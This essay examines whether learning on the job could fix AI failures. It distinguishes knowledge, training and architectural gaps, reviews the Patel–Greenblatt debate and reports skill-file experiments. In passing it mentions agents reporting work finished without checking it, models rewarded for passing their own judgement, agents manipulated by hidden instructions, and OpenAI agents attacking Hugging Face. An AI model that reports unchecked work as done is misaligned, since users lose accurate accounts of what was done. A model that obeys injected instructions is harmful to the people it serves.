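# Which AI failures could learning on the job fix? Missing knowledge versus limits of architecture

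## How a deployed model works and where its failures can come from

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. A developer trains it on a very large body of writing, and then on many worked tasks, before releasing it to answer questions, write software or do office work. Its abilities are uneven. The same model may solve a competition problem that defeats most mathematics graduates, then put an expense claim under the wrong heading or miscount the letters in a word. Most of a new employee's mistakes go away within weeks. Whether a model's mistakes would also go away if it could learn on the job depends on their cause. Some come from missing information that a colleague could have supplied in a sentence, and others from how the designers built the model. Following a single request through a model helps show how the design causes mistakes.

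### One request, step by step

Suppose an accounts clerk types "Is the Henderson invoice overdue?" A program called the tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word may be two or three. Each token has a number in a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model works with these numbers, so it has no direct access to the spelling.

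The model replaces each number with a vector, a list of several thousand values, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two steps. In the first, called attention, the vector at each position takes in information from the vectors before it, so the vector for "overdue" can reflect that the sentence is about an invoice. In the second, a small network transforms each vector separately. Both steps are arithmetic with the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. The designers fix the number of layers when they build the model. A few dozen is common, and some large models have over a hundred. In the standard design, an easy question passes through as many layers as a hard one.

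After the final layer, the model uses the last token's vector to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. It adds that token to the end of the text and runs the model again. Each run through all the layers is called a forward pass, so a reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred passes.

Each pass computes a probability distribution π_θ(· | c) over possible next tokens, where θ is the weights and c is the model's entire input. Producing a reply does not change θ. If the clerk explains on Monday that Henderson always has sixty days to pay, the explanation will not affect Tuesday's replies unless some program puts it into c again.

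c is usually called the context, meaning the text and images given to the model for the task at hand. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI systems go on learning after training, describes two limits on the context, a hard ceiling and a soft one. The hard ceiling is length, since even a window of a million tokens is finite. The soft ceiling is attention, because models use a long context unevenly and a fact in the middle may have little influence on the answer.

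### Chain of thought, tools and the harness

A model with a fixed stack of layers does a fixed amount of computation per token. If it has to answer in one token, the number of layers limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence, each building on the one before. Developers loosen this limit by having the model write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Each intermediate token adds another forward pass, which can use the tokens written before it. With L layers and T tokens of intermediate text, the longest possible sequence grows from about L layer steps to about L × T. The model can also use the text to store intermediate results.

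The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. To find out about the Henderson invoice, the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a ledger search for that customer. The harness detects the request, runs the search and adds the result to the context, which the model processes in its next forward pass. An agent is a model that works through a task in many such steps. Hou and colleagues sort what a harness holds into memory (past conversations and stored facts), skills (procedures and tools that the model can call on) and protocols (standing instructions and formats). People can read and edit all of these without changing the weights.

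According to Anthropic's documentation, every session of its programming agent, Claude Code, starts with an empty context. Two sets of text files carry knowledge from one session to the next: instructions that the user writes, and notes that the agent writes from the user's corrections. The harness loads both at the start. According to an Anthropic support page, the instruction file arrives as an ordinary message directly after the system's own instructions. Anthropic recommends keeping each instruction file under 200 lines, because longer files take up more context and the agent follows them less well. Longer procedures belong in skill files, which the agent reads only when a task calls for them.

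### Jaggedness

Jaggedness is the unevenness of an AI system's abilities across tasks that people find similarly hard. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) traces the term to 2023 work by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on knowledge workers, in which the division between tasks AI could and could not do did not match what people found difficult. Morris and colleagues propose a way to measure jaggedness. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which gives the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average. They cap extreme values, for instance at three in either direction, and use the spread of the results across tasks as a jaggedness index. An index of zero means that the model is equally far above or below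 people on every task.

Their worked example uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a 2025 mathematics competition for strong school students, it scored 13.20 against a human average of 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, which put it 1.99 standard deviations above the average. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, or 1.02 standard deviations below. The next generation, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75% on the puzzles and improved slightly in mathematics, and the index fell from 1.50 to 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to characterise a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method.

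An index of this kind describes the profile of a model's abilities but doesn't identify its cause. Morris and colleagues write that the evidence makes jaggedness a structural property of current architectures and ways of scaling them up, but they also suggest that different training data might smooth the profile and some kinds of later training might sharpen it. Their figures compare a model without tools to people without tools. Both would have different profiles if they had a calculator and a search engine.

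### Three kinds of gap

A failure can come from a knowledge gap, where the model lacks information about the job, the organisation or the domain. For example, the accounts agent pays a large invoice on one manager's approval because nobody has told it that the firm requires two. Failures like this go away once the model has the missing information. Anthropic advises users to put whatever a new teammate would need to be productive in the instruction file, which is also a rule of thumb for spotting such gaps.

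Other failures come from the model's architecture. Suppose someone describes a shell game with six cups and a long list of swaps, then asks the model for the ball's final position in one word, with nothing written beforehand. Each swap depends on the last, so a long enough list needs more sequential steps than the model's layers can perform. This is an architectural gap, which no added information or training can remove. In this case, the model can work around it by writing down the ball's position after every swap or by running a few lines of code.

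These two kinds don't cover every failure, because a model that still fails after an explanation is often capable of succeeding. For example, an agent might update a spreadsheet and report the job finished without reopening the file to check the totals. It has a tool for opening files and an instruction to check its work, and nothing about its layers or tokens prevents it from checking, but training has not made checking a reliable habit. This is a training gap, a failure that the architecture could avoid but that training so far has not removed.

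*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four settings: a code repository, a file system, a simulated laboratory and a database. The researchers scored each task before the agent could learn from it. When they kept records of the agent's earlier attempts in its context, mean success rose from 28.8% to 49.4%. The agent also looked things up less often, perhaps because it was reusing what the records held about the setting, but it frequently skipped inspecting and verifying the current task. Adding reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded attempts more likely, helped restore these checks while lookups stayed low. The added information had therefore led the agent to skip checks, and changing the weights without changing the architecture at least partly fixed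 this. The evidence comes from one small model, and the skipped checks were partly a side effect of the records, so it shows that training gaps exist but not how common they are.

A failure is a knowledge gap if some context c containing the missing information would fix it with the weights θ unchanged. It is a training gap if no such context would fix it but some other setting of the weights, θ′, would. It is an architectural gap if no setting of the weights would fix it within the forward passes and tools available. For the first definition, the missing information must be something a new employee might pick up, such as the rule about two approvals, rather than the decision on this particular invoice, because a context containing the finished answer would fix almost any failure.

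Even so, the causes of a failure can be hard to tell apart. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code treats its instruction files as context and does not enforce them, so an agent may break a rule it has been given. The rule may have been badly worded or lost among two hundred others, which is still a problem of information, or the model may follow such rules unreliably. It is harder still to tell whether a failure comes from the weights or the architecture, because nobody can try every setting of the weights. If one training run fails to remove a weakness, another run with different examples might still remove it.

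### Learning on the job as an update rule

On-the-job learning means improvement from experience and feedback gathered in use, stored in the weights or in the harness. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which presents a benchmark of professional assignments arranged in sequences, puts it as a rule:

(new weights, new stored state) = U(old weights, old stored state, experience)

The stored state is whatever the harness retains for later use, such as notes, skill files and records of past cases. Experience covers the agent's actions, their results, and any corrections or rewards. U is the procedure that turns experience into stored state, which can be anything from adding a line to a text file to a training run. Hou and colleagues count a change as learning only if something persists. A system that searches longer or samples several answers may do better on one question, but it is the same system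 afterwards. By this standard, a chain of thought counts as learning only if something from it is saved in the notes or the weights, however much it improves the answer.

In most agents in use today, U changes only the stored state and leaves the weights as they were. All 17 combinations of model and harness in the *Continual Learning Exam* worked this way. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which describes an agent that rewrites its own skill files, gives the usual reason, that continual updates to the weights are costly and complex. Updates can also cause forgetting, because every task shares the same weights and a change that helps with one task can damage another. A company that serves many customers from one model therefore has good reason to leave its weights alone.

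In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026) observe that existing models cannot transfer what they pick up in context into long-term storage, and propose a periodic offline phase that moves it into the weights. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, Google's post presenting the method on 27 October 2026 specified that this process happens within a fixed architecture and under training rules that people define.

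An agent that changes only its stored state is best suited to fixing knowledge gaps, because a text file can hold the missing information. Mirtaheri and colleagues got most of their improvement this way, and adding weight updates to the best record-keeping method raised mean success by another 2.2 percentage points. But *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, and concludes that changing the prompt alone is insufficient in most of its settings. One method, which rewrites the model's instructions, gained almost 40% on financial questions and lost nearly all of that gain after the next stage, which was about biology. Another, which edits a list of lessons item by item, was slightly steadier, but its score also fell after the biology stage. The two studies' results can be reconciled because Mirtaheri and colleagues'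 successive tasks shared one environment, so old notes stayed relevant, while the second study moved the model between unrelated subjects with a single text at the front of every task. A harness that loads skill files by subject might lose less of its gains when the subject changes.

Stored text can fix only some training gaps. A note telling the agent to run the tests before committing code often produces the habit, but when it doesn't, the weights have to change, and on most deployed systems only the developer can change them. Stored text may also preserve bad habits. *Learning on the Job*, a 2026 study of agents with frozen weights, cites an earlier finding that notes written by one model can lower another model's score below what it gets without notes, because they carry the first model's shortcuts along with the knowledge.

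Learning on the job changes only weights and stored state, so it can't alter architectural features such as the number of layers, how the tokenizer splits words or how the system processes images. Experience can still teach an agent to work around these limits. After a few corrections, for example, an agent that miscounts letters might have an instruction in its skill files to count them by running code. The errors would stop, although the underlying limit would remain. How much learning on the job could achieve therefore depends a good deal on how many architectural failures have such workarounds and whether the agent recognises when to use them.

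The following sections cover how to tell which of the three kinds of gap caused a given failure, when all three may produce the same wrong answer. They also cover what share of the failures people meet in practice could be fixed by learning on the job, whether that learning changes only the stored state or also the weights.

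## The claim that AI's main weakness is not learning on the job, and the replies

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, made the best-known argument about AI's failure to learn on the job. In a June 2025 essay, he argued that employers get little ordinary labour out of language models because the models don't improve with practice as an employee does (Patel, 2025).

### Patel's argument

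Patel estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast on top of language models. He asked models to tidy automatic transcripts, pick out clips worth posting and write essays with him passage by passage. These short, text-in, text-out tasks ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things over time, such as what the audience responded to, what excited him and how to improve their own workflow. Patel thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and collect small improvements, and only secondarily because of raw intelligence. A model's user can do little except rewrite its instructions.

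Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom has to leave at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play. Patel thinks no student would learn this way, however good the notes became.

From this, Patel estimated that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have gone away if AI progress had stopped in June 2025. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that companies could automate white-collar tasks within five years even if progress stalled, because data on each task is easy enough to collect. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, and that by 2032 one could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

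The saxophone is a doubtful comparison for much office work. A beginner lacks the skill itself, which is more like a training gap, and Patel is probably right that notes aren't enough to close it. A model arrives with broad skills and often lacks only the particulars of the job, a knowledge gap that notes can close. It is closer to a trained saxophonist joining a new band, who could learn a lot from a page of notes about how the band plays.

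Patel's experience of writing essays with a model is better evidence. The model's first few suggestions were bad, but they became good after he rewrote the paragraph himself and showed it his version. The model lost all of this when the session ended. Claude Code, which condenses a long session into a summary to save space, would often undo an improvement he and the agent had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. In both cases the model had the information it needed and then lost it, which suggests a problem with storage more than with learning. Patel's stronger claim, that text can't carry this kind of experience, would look right if agents with complete, well-organised records edited no better after six months than in their first week.

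### Greenblatt: other weaknesses matter more, and the gap is one of degree

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed in a comment under the essay that learning on the job is useful. Like Patel, he doubted that companies would automate office work on a massive scale without further AI progress. But he thought other problems limited AI on most useful tasks. In software engineering, the agents of mid-2025 could not match what a person could do in three hours, typically because they were bad at working as agents or were generally confused. More experience with a particular employer would not obviously have helped with either problem.

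Coding agents have since improved a great deal, though their weights stay fixed during use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel (2026) in a February interview that some of the company's engineers no longer write any code. He also said that users rarely complain that Claude Code is unfamiliar with their codebase or lacks a year's experience at their company. Amodei's company sells Claude Code, so he isn't neutral. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase serves as an external memory, which he doubted many other jobs have. If models with no memory of their employer take over editing or accounting as quickly as they took over coding, that will support Greenblatt's view, but a stall outside software would make Patel's explanation more plausible.

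Missing context can't fully explain AI's failures even in software, the field where an agent can most easily read what it needs. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an essay written after OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, describes models as extraordinarily jagged within software engineering, with worse judgement than an intern's in many areas. This is an author's impression, not a measurement.

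Greenblatt also disputed Patel's view that reinforcement learning can't resemble the way people learn. He thinks people mostly learn by noticing when something went well or badly, because a colleague tells them or they look at the result, and then adjusting. Developers could train an AI on the same signals, though it would currently learn less well than a person. Models are worse at judging their own work, especially when training rewards them for whatever passes that judgement. They also learn less from each example, which matters most when feedback is rare. He regards both shortfalls as matters of degree and thinks AI is improving on both.

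Some researchers still consider poor self-checking a central weakness. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason that superintelligent AI might not have transformed the world by 2036. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said that models end up limited by the areas where their judgement is worse or where they can't check themselves well enough. Beren Millidge of Zyphra, which develops open models, named a failure to generalise combined with unsolved continual learning (learning that goes on after training), though he thought this outcome unlikely. An experiment could separate Greenblatt's two shortfalls by giving an agent a reliable outside verdict on every attempt. If the agent then improved as fast as a person, poor self-checking would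 have been holding it back. If it still improved slowly, the limit would be how much it learns per example.

On learning per example, Patel has since collected figures suggesting that the difference is too large to be one of degree. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is at least 50,000 times as much. He then asks whether larger models would close the gap, using a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 in what became known as the Chinchilla paper:

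prediction error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. An infinitely large model would remove the middle term. The last term could then be larger without raising the total error, so the model could train on less data. With the paper's constants, this reduces the data needed by only about a factor of ten. Patel concludes that human learning follows a different curve altogether.

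However, the formula describes training from scratch, while a deployed model starts its job already trained. Patel answers that even trained models need examples from hundreds of experts to gain each further skill. That is true of training, but his essay-writing model learned something about his taste from a few rewritten paragraphs in its context. Patel accepts in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, also from June 2026, that learning within a session has clearly been getting more efficient. Greenblatt's view would gain support if each new generation of models needed fewer corrections to reach a given standard on an unfamiliar job, and Patel's view would gain support if that number stayed level for several generations.

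Greenblatt doesn't expect AI to match people's learning efficiency soon. He estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations over a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. He reasons that if a model learned as much as a person from each example and each unit of computation, those runs would already produce something vastly superhuman. He expects developers to make up for inefficient learning in other ways, such as building many practice environments, or training a model once and running many copies of it.

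Greenblatt thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's podcast tasks, and that no company had yet made this easy to do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) replied to a similar argument with the example of a biologist who decides whether dots on a slide are macrophages, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel objects that every laboratory prepares slides differently and every job contains hundreds of such small tasks, so a separate training run for each would cost more than it saved. This objection would no longer hold if an agent could set up and check its own small training runs for less than it costs to explain the task to a person.

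### Kokotajlo: faster AI research would close the gap

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, also commented on the June essay. He agreed with most of it but gave even odds that flexible learning would be in use by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He expected AI to surpass the best human programmers in early 2028. Research on algorithms would then speed up, and again once AI could do all of AI research. An advance that seems likely to take until 2032 at today's pace might therefore arrive in 2028. In his scenario, developers start with a crude method in early 2027, fine-tuning their models every week and later every day, partly on data from real work. Better methods replace it by the middle of the year.

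Patel replied in December that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn is unlikely to discover how to build that ability. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because engineers design machines to do things that people can't. It is stronger if research depends on judgement that builds up over years of experiments. Patel also pointed out that laboratories pay for environments in which models practise using web browsers and spreadsheets, which would be a waste if automated researchers were about to make such practice unnecessary. But a company that expects automated researchers soon could still reasonably pay for this practice, because customers will pay for spreadsheet skills now.

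In February 2026, Amodei told Patel he thought coding models sped up work by 15–20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. The increase fits Kokotajlo's account, but the speedup is far below what his timetable requires by 2028. Schulman said in September that a model that writes far more code than a person still doesn't make a researcher a hundred times as productive. Even if Kokotajlo is right that agents will surpass the best programmers, his reply will fail if new learning methods keep arriving at the old rate.

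### What Patel has changed since 2025

Patel still holds the central claim. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he retold the saxophone story and wrote that AIs can't do whole jobs as well as people if all they can pass between sessions is text files.

He has changed his mind about how the problem will be solved. In June 2025 he expected models to become much more valuable once they could learn continually, though he thought a broken early version would come first. By December he was comparing continual learning to learning from examples in context, which has improved gradually since GPT-3, and he thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. He also predicted that by 2030 labs would have made significant progress on continual learning but still not have automated all knowledge work, because something else would turn out to be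 missing. That brings him closer to Greenblatt, who had said other weaknesses mattered too.

His view of the models has also improved a little. In the February interview he rated their choice of clips at perhaps seven out of ten. An advertisement on his September 2026 episode describes an agent his team uses to go through transcripts, suggest edits based on a file of his preferences and send him the best clips for review. A paid advertisement is weak evidence that the agent does this well, but choosing clips was one of the three tasks in his original complaint, and a file of preferences is the kind of note he considers insufficient for a whole job. He still reviews the clips and has editors.

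### Toner: some context is hard to write down

Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the text of an October 2025 talk, gives a different reason for AI to remain uneven, which is that the context of some jobs may be hard to get into a model in the first place. A codebase is easy because it is already text. Her example of a hard case is a colleague at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, who works almost full-time on the centre's finances. The colleague uses several awkward university portals and consults guidance spread over several documents, some out of date. She has to know whom to ask when something doesn't work, who can approve an exception, and whether to email, phone or message them. She also has to stay on good terms with these people so that they will help. Toner doesn't consider the work exceptionally demanding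 intellectually, but thinks its context would be very hard to paste into a context window, and that a system built for Georgetown would be of little use elsewhere.

Most of this is an ordinary knowledge gap, and it makes learning on the job look more necessary, because an agent would have to collect the information itself over months. Amodei described something similar when Patel asked about video editing. An agent with full control of a computer would study Patel's earlier interviews and past edits, read what viewers said, and question him and his staff. The difficult part of Toner's example is the good relations, which are not information. A trial could give an agent accounts on the portals, email and chat for a year and count how often someone had to step in to help it. If that number fell steadily as the agent's notes grew, the context could be written down. If the agent knew the right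 person to ask and that person still didn't help, better memory wouldn't fix the problem.

Toner lists three other sources of jaggedness:

- **Verification.** Reinforcement learning works well where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. It is much harder to set up for business strategy, event planning or arranging children's summer camps.
- **Adversaries.** Scientists using AI in their own laboratory face nobody who wants it to fail. Agents on the open web or in military use do, and attackers can still manipulate them with hidden instructions.
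- **Physical work.** Even mostly mental jobs involve some of it, such as an event planner walking through a venue. Toner doubts that an AI without hands-on experience could advise her husband, a chemist, as well as a colleague who had spent decades in laboratories.

Learning on the job would help with only some of these barriers. A year of experience could supply feedback on event planning that no training environment offers. It would help less against attackers, who also adapt, and would do nothing about the lack of a body. Toner doesn't claim that any of the barriers is permanent. She expects progress on them at different speeds, so it would count against her view if the weak areas caught up together.

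### Whether long contexts make further learning unnecessary

Amodei's main reply to Patel in February 2026 was that current methods may already be enough to reach what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, or at least to get most of the way there. He argued that training gives a model broader knowledge than any person has, and that the context lets it learn the particulars of a job, though he called this somewhat weaker and more short-term than human learning. He said a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. Anthropic was also working on models that learn individually on the job, which he thought had a good chance of success within one or two years. He gave about even odds that an AI would match a video editor with six months' experience within one to three years.

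Patel objected that context lengths had hardly grown since 2023 and that users report worse results when contexts become very long. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that context lengths have been growing thirtyfold a year and that models are getting much better at using them. It agrees, however, that current windows are too short for much continual learning. Amodei blamed the worse results on companies training models at one context length and serving them at a longer one. He considered training and serving models at longer context lengths to be engineering problems.

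The context length needed depends on what the context includes. Patel's estimate of a lifetime's reading and listening assumes about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, a person would read and hear about two million words in six months of full-time work, or about 1,000 hours. That is only a few times what a million-token window holds. A record of everything on an editor's screen would be far larger, because images and video use up tokens much faster.

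In *The next big breakthrough*, Patel sets out the case for long contexts and then rejects it, partly because of memory. For every token in the context, the server's KV cache stores vectors that attention will need later, so an agent that kept everything would need more memory every day. Patel argues that people instead compress their experience, which also helps them apply it to new cases, and that for a model this means changing the weights. Knowledge left in a context also benefits only the sessions that contain it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to amnesia and suggests that learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume.

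Patel also doubts that companies can train models in advance for every job. A thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same programming task in identical simulations, but they can't all try the same purchase on Amazon's real website, and nobody can replay a court case or an election. He thinks this partly explains why models learned to use computers more slowly than they learned to code. Amodei told him that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in fifteen months.

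Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, rejects fixed weights on more general grounds. According to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, hold that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating its approximations. They are building a company on this idea, and Sutton thinks the forgetting that weight updates cause can be cured. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that continual learning is important.

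One test would give two copies of a model the same six months of work, keeping the full record in one copy's context and training the other on it. If the first copy did as well as the second on new assignments at a tolerable cost, Amodei would be right that long contexts can mostly substitute for updating the weights. If the first copy could recall the earlier work but handled new cases no better than a copy without that experience, Patel and Sutton would be right that a model has to update its weights to learn from experience.

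## Supplying the missing information to see whether the failure goes away

Patel and Greenblatt disagree about how many of a model's failures come from not knowing the job. For any set of tasks, an experimenter can learn a good deal about this by giving the model the information it seems to lack and running the tasks again.

### How the test works

Suppose an experimenter wants to know why the accounts agent keeps paying invoices it should hold. She has it process a hundred invoices whose correct treatment she knows, using its ordinary instructions. Then she resets everything, puts the firm's payment policy where the agent can read it, and has it process the same invoices again. The weights, tools and scoring haven't changed, so any difference comes from the policy or from chance. Because a model can give different answers to the same input, she runs each invoice several times under both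 conditions and compares the results invoice by invoice.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this design on 87 tasks from eight fields, including natural science, finance and office work. Most of the tasks would take a specialist one to four hours, and each comes with skill files that explain how to do that kind of work. In each run, the agent attempted a task with or without the files in a fresh, isolated computer environment, and a program checked the result. The researchers aimed for three runs of every task under each condition, for each of 18 combinations of model and harness. The average success rate was 33.9% without the files and 50.5% with them.

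A gain of 16.6 percentage points means little without knowing how many tasks the agents had failed. The share of failures rescued is

r = (S_with − S_without) / (1 − S_without)

where S_with and S_without are the success rates with and without the information. For example, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness succeeded on 46.8% of the tasks without the files, so it failed on 53.2%. With the files it succeeded on 66.5%, a gain of 19.7 points, and r = 19.7 / 53.2 = 37%. The files rescued a bit more than a third of its failures. Li and colleagues report the same quantity under the name normalized gain, which comes from research on physics teaching. Its average over the 18 combinations was 25.5%.

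The formula lets us compare agents with different starting points. In OpenHands, an open-source harness, GPT-5.5 gained 15.8 points from 51.5%, and the smaller MiniMax M2.7 gained 16.8 points from 18.1%. The gains were similar, but r was 32.6% for GPT-5.5 and only 20.5% for MiniMax, because MiniMax started with many more failures.

New information can also break tasks that used to work, and r subtracts these losses. If w is the share of runs that change from failure to success and l the share that change from success to failure, then r = (w − l) / (1 − S_without). *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports counts that show the effect. The researchers work at Zep AI, which sells a service that writes skill files from records of agents' work, so they were testing their own product. In one comparison, the small model GPT-6 Luna made 441 attempts at AppWorld, a set of tasks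 in simulated phone and office apps. Without skill files, 302 attempts succeeded and 139 failed. With the files, 108 of the failures became successes and 25 of the successes became failures. The files therefore fixed 78% of the failures, but r was (108 − 25) / 139, or 60%. Repeating the experiment without the files would also have changed some results in each direction by chance. These changes tend to cancel in r, which makes it the safer figure.

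If supplying the information reliably makes the failure go away, the same weights and tools can do the task given a suitable text, so the failure was not an architectural gap. The result is weaker evidence that the model lacked the information, because the text may have prompted the model to use something it had already learned but seldom acted on. The failure would then be a training gap that the text happens to fix. This difference hardly matters to an employer, because a file containing the text fixes the failure either way.

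### Facts and procedures

A new clerk needs facts, such as the amount above which two managers must approve a payment, and procedures, such as the order in which to check an invoice. In *Science CUA*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested the two kinds of knowledge separately. Their agents operated six scientific programs, including the graphing calculator KAlgebra and the night-sky simulator Celestia. Agents first read the programs' manuals and wrote skill files, which give the steps for particular jobs, and reference files, which list commands, syntax and permitted values. The researchers then ran the model Grok-4.6 on 168 tasks under four conditions.

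| Files available to Grok-4.6 | Average success | Extra tasks solved, of 168 | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.47% | | |
| Skill files only | 40.09% | 4 | 4.2% |
| Reference files only | 40.62% | 5 | 5.0% |
| Both | 44.70% | 13 | 11.6% |

The averages weight each program equally, and the numbers of extra tasks are calculated from the success rates on each program. Alone, procedures and facts helped about equally, as they differed by only one task, which could easily be chance. Together they fixed more failures than the sum of their separate gains. One KAlgebra task, which allowed only five turns, shows why. With only the reference files, the agent used up its turns looking for the menu that loads a script. With only the skill files, it loaded the script but left the calculation in symbols because it didn't know the right function. With both, it finished the task. When the same model ran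 in its own harness, Grok Build, the gains roughly added up, and r was 6.7% for skill files, 9.0% for reference files and 17.0% for both.

The manuals made no difference in Lean 4, a program that checks formal proofs, where Grok-4.6 solved 3 of 26 tasks under all four conditions. Li and colleagues explain that the general guide to Lean seldom contains the specialised proofs these tasks require. A person who had only read the guide would probably fail them too, so we can infer little about the model's architecture from this result.

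Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, studied why skill files help. They collected records of agents' successful and failed attempts at command-line tasks. From the same records they made either a cleaned-up log or a skill file, and compared 528 sets of three attempts at a task. The success rate was 59.1% without help, 55.9% with the log and 61.9% with the skill file. The skill file therefore cut the failure rate by only about 7% (r), partly because the average includes files deliberately made from failed attempts alone.

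A language model then compared the records in each set and classified how the skill file had affected the agent. In 65.7% of cases the file had given the agent a workable procedure, such as an order of steps or a list of checks. It had supplied knowledge the agent lacked in only 4.5%. With the file, errors in setting up the software fell from 5.3% of attempts to 0.2%, and output in the wrong format fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. Attempts with a faulty algorithm fell only from 8.3% to 7.4%, and attempts in which the agent judged its work by looking it over, without running it, fell only from 12.5% to 11.7%. This last failure resembles that of the spreadsheet agent that doesn't reopen its file, and its small decline suggests that a written procedure often isn't enough to make a model check its work.

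The 4.5% doesn't show that agents rarely lack facts, because these skill files came from agents' own earlier attempts and could hold only facts that an agent had already found. In the Science CUA experiments, where the facts came from manuals, reference files helped as much as procedures did. A command-line benchmark also leaves out most of what Toner's colleague in Georgetown's finance office has to know, such as who can approve an exception.

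### Information from experts and information from models

On SkillsBench, people with experience of the work wrote the files independently of the test. Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skill files for the task and then work with only those. The agents' success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than without any files, while the experts' files raised the same agents' rates by 18.2 to 24.8 points. According to the records of the attempts, some agents never opened the files they had written, some used effort on writing that they needed for the task, and some followed their own confident mistakes. An agent that writes a guide before trying the task can only include what it already knows, so the guide can't close a knowledge gap.

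Files that models write after an attempt can help if someone has checked whether the attempt worked. Chalef and colleagues had a strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, attempt 625 tasks from EnterpriseOps-Gym, which simulates business operations such as personnel, email and customer service under written policies. A program checked the final state of the company's database after each attempt, and the Zep service wrote skill files from the attempts that passed. Three cheaper models then tried the same tasks with and without the files, each at three levels of reasoning effort. The files raised success rates by 8.4 to 11.4 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and effort, which gives an r between 14% and 18%.

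All three cheaper models did better with the files at the lowest reasoning effort than without them at the highest. GPT-6 Luna, for instance, succeeded on 37.9% of tasks with the files at low effort and 33.3% without them at maximum effort. Longer reasoning evidently didn't make up for the missing information, as one would expect if the models failed for lack of knowledge. On a simulated bank's help desk, however, two of the three models gained more from extra reasoning than from the files, so more of their failures there probably came from too little computation or searching.

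Jiang and colleagues varied the number of successful and failed attempts used to write each skill file. On one set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 59.4% of the time without a file, 75.5% with a file made from five successes and 51.6% with a file made from five failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 50.0% of the time without a file. With a file made from three successes and two failures, it succeeded 74.6% of the time when the model writing the file had information on which attempts had succeeded, and 40.0% when it didn't. An agent that writes notes on the job would therefore need reliable feedback from a customer, a colleague or a checking program on which of its attempts had succeeded.

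### What makes the rescued share look too large

The most obvious danger is that a file contains the answer. SkillsBench required each file to cover a class of problems, and an automatic check rejected files that included the task's own filenames, special numbers or expected outputs. But the ten tasks with the largest gains, which averaged 67 points, often came with files that specified the output format the checking program tested for. On one of them, the success rate rose from 1.9% to 94.4%. Such details are legitimate job knowledge, since new employees also have to learn how the finance department wants its spreadsheets laid out. However, a gain that comes from them might not carry over to an employer with different rules.

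Chalef and colleagues searched their skill files for values from the hidden checks and found nothing that would give the answers away. But the cheaper models were repeating tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 had already attempted, and a file made from a successful attempt comes close to a worked solution. The files raised success by 11.0 to 18.2 points on tasks the stronger model had solved, and by 2.0 to 5.6 points on tasks it had failed. In an earlier experiment, the researchers made files from some of the tasks and tested them on 152 others. Only four combinations of model and effort showed a clear gain, of 3.9 to 5.3 points. The figures from repeated tasks may be right for an office that gets the same request every week, but they are too optimistic for new work.

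SkillsBench rejected candidate tasks on which the files made no measurable difference. This makes sense for comparing agents' use of skill files, but it leaves out many of the failures that information can't fix. The average r of 25.5% is therefore probably higher than it would be for a random sample of failures at work.

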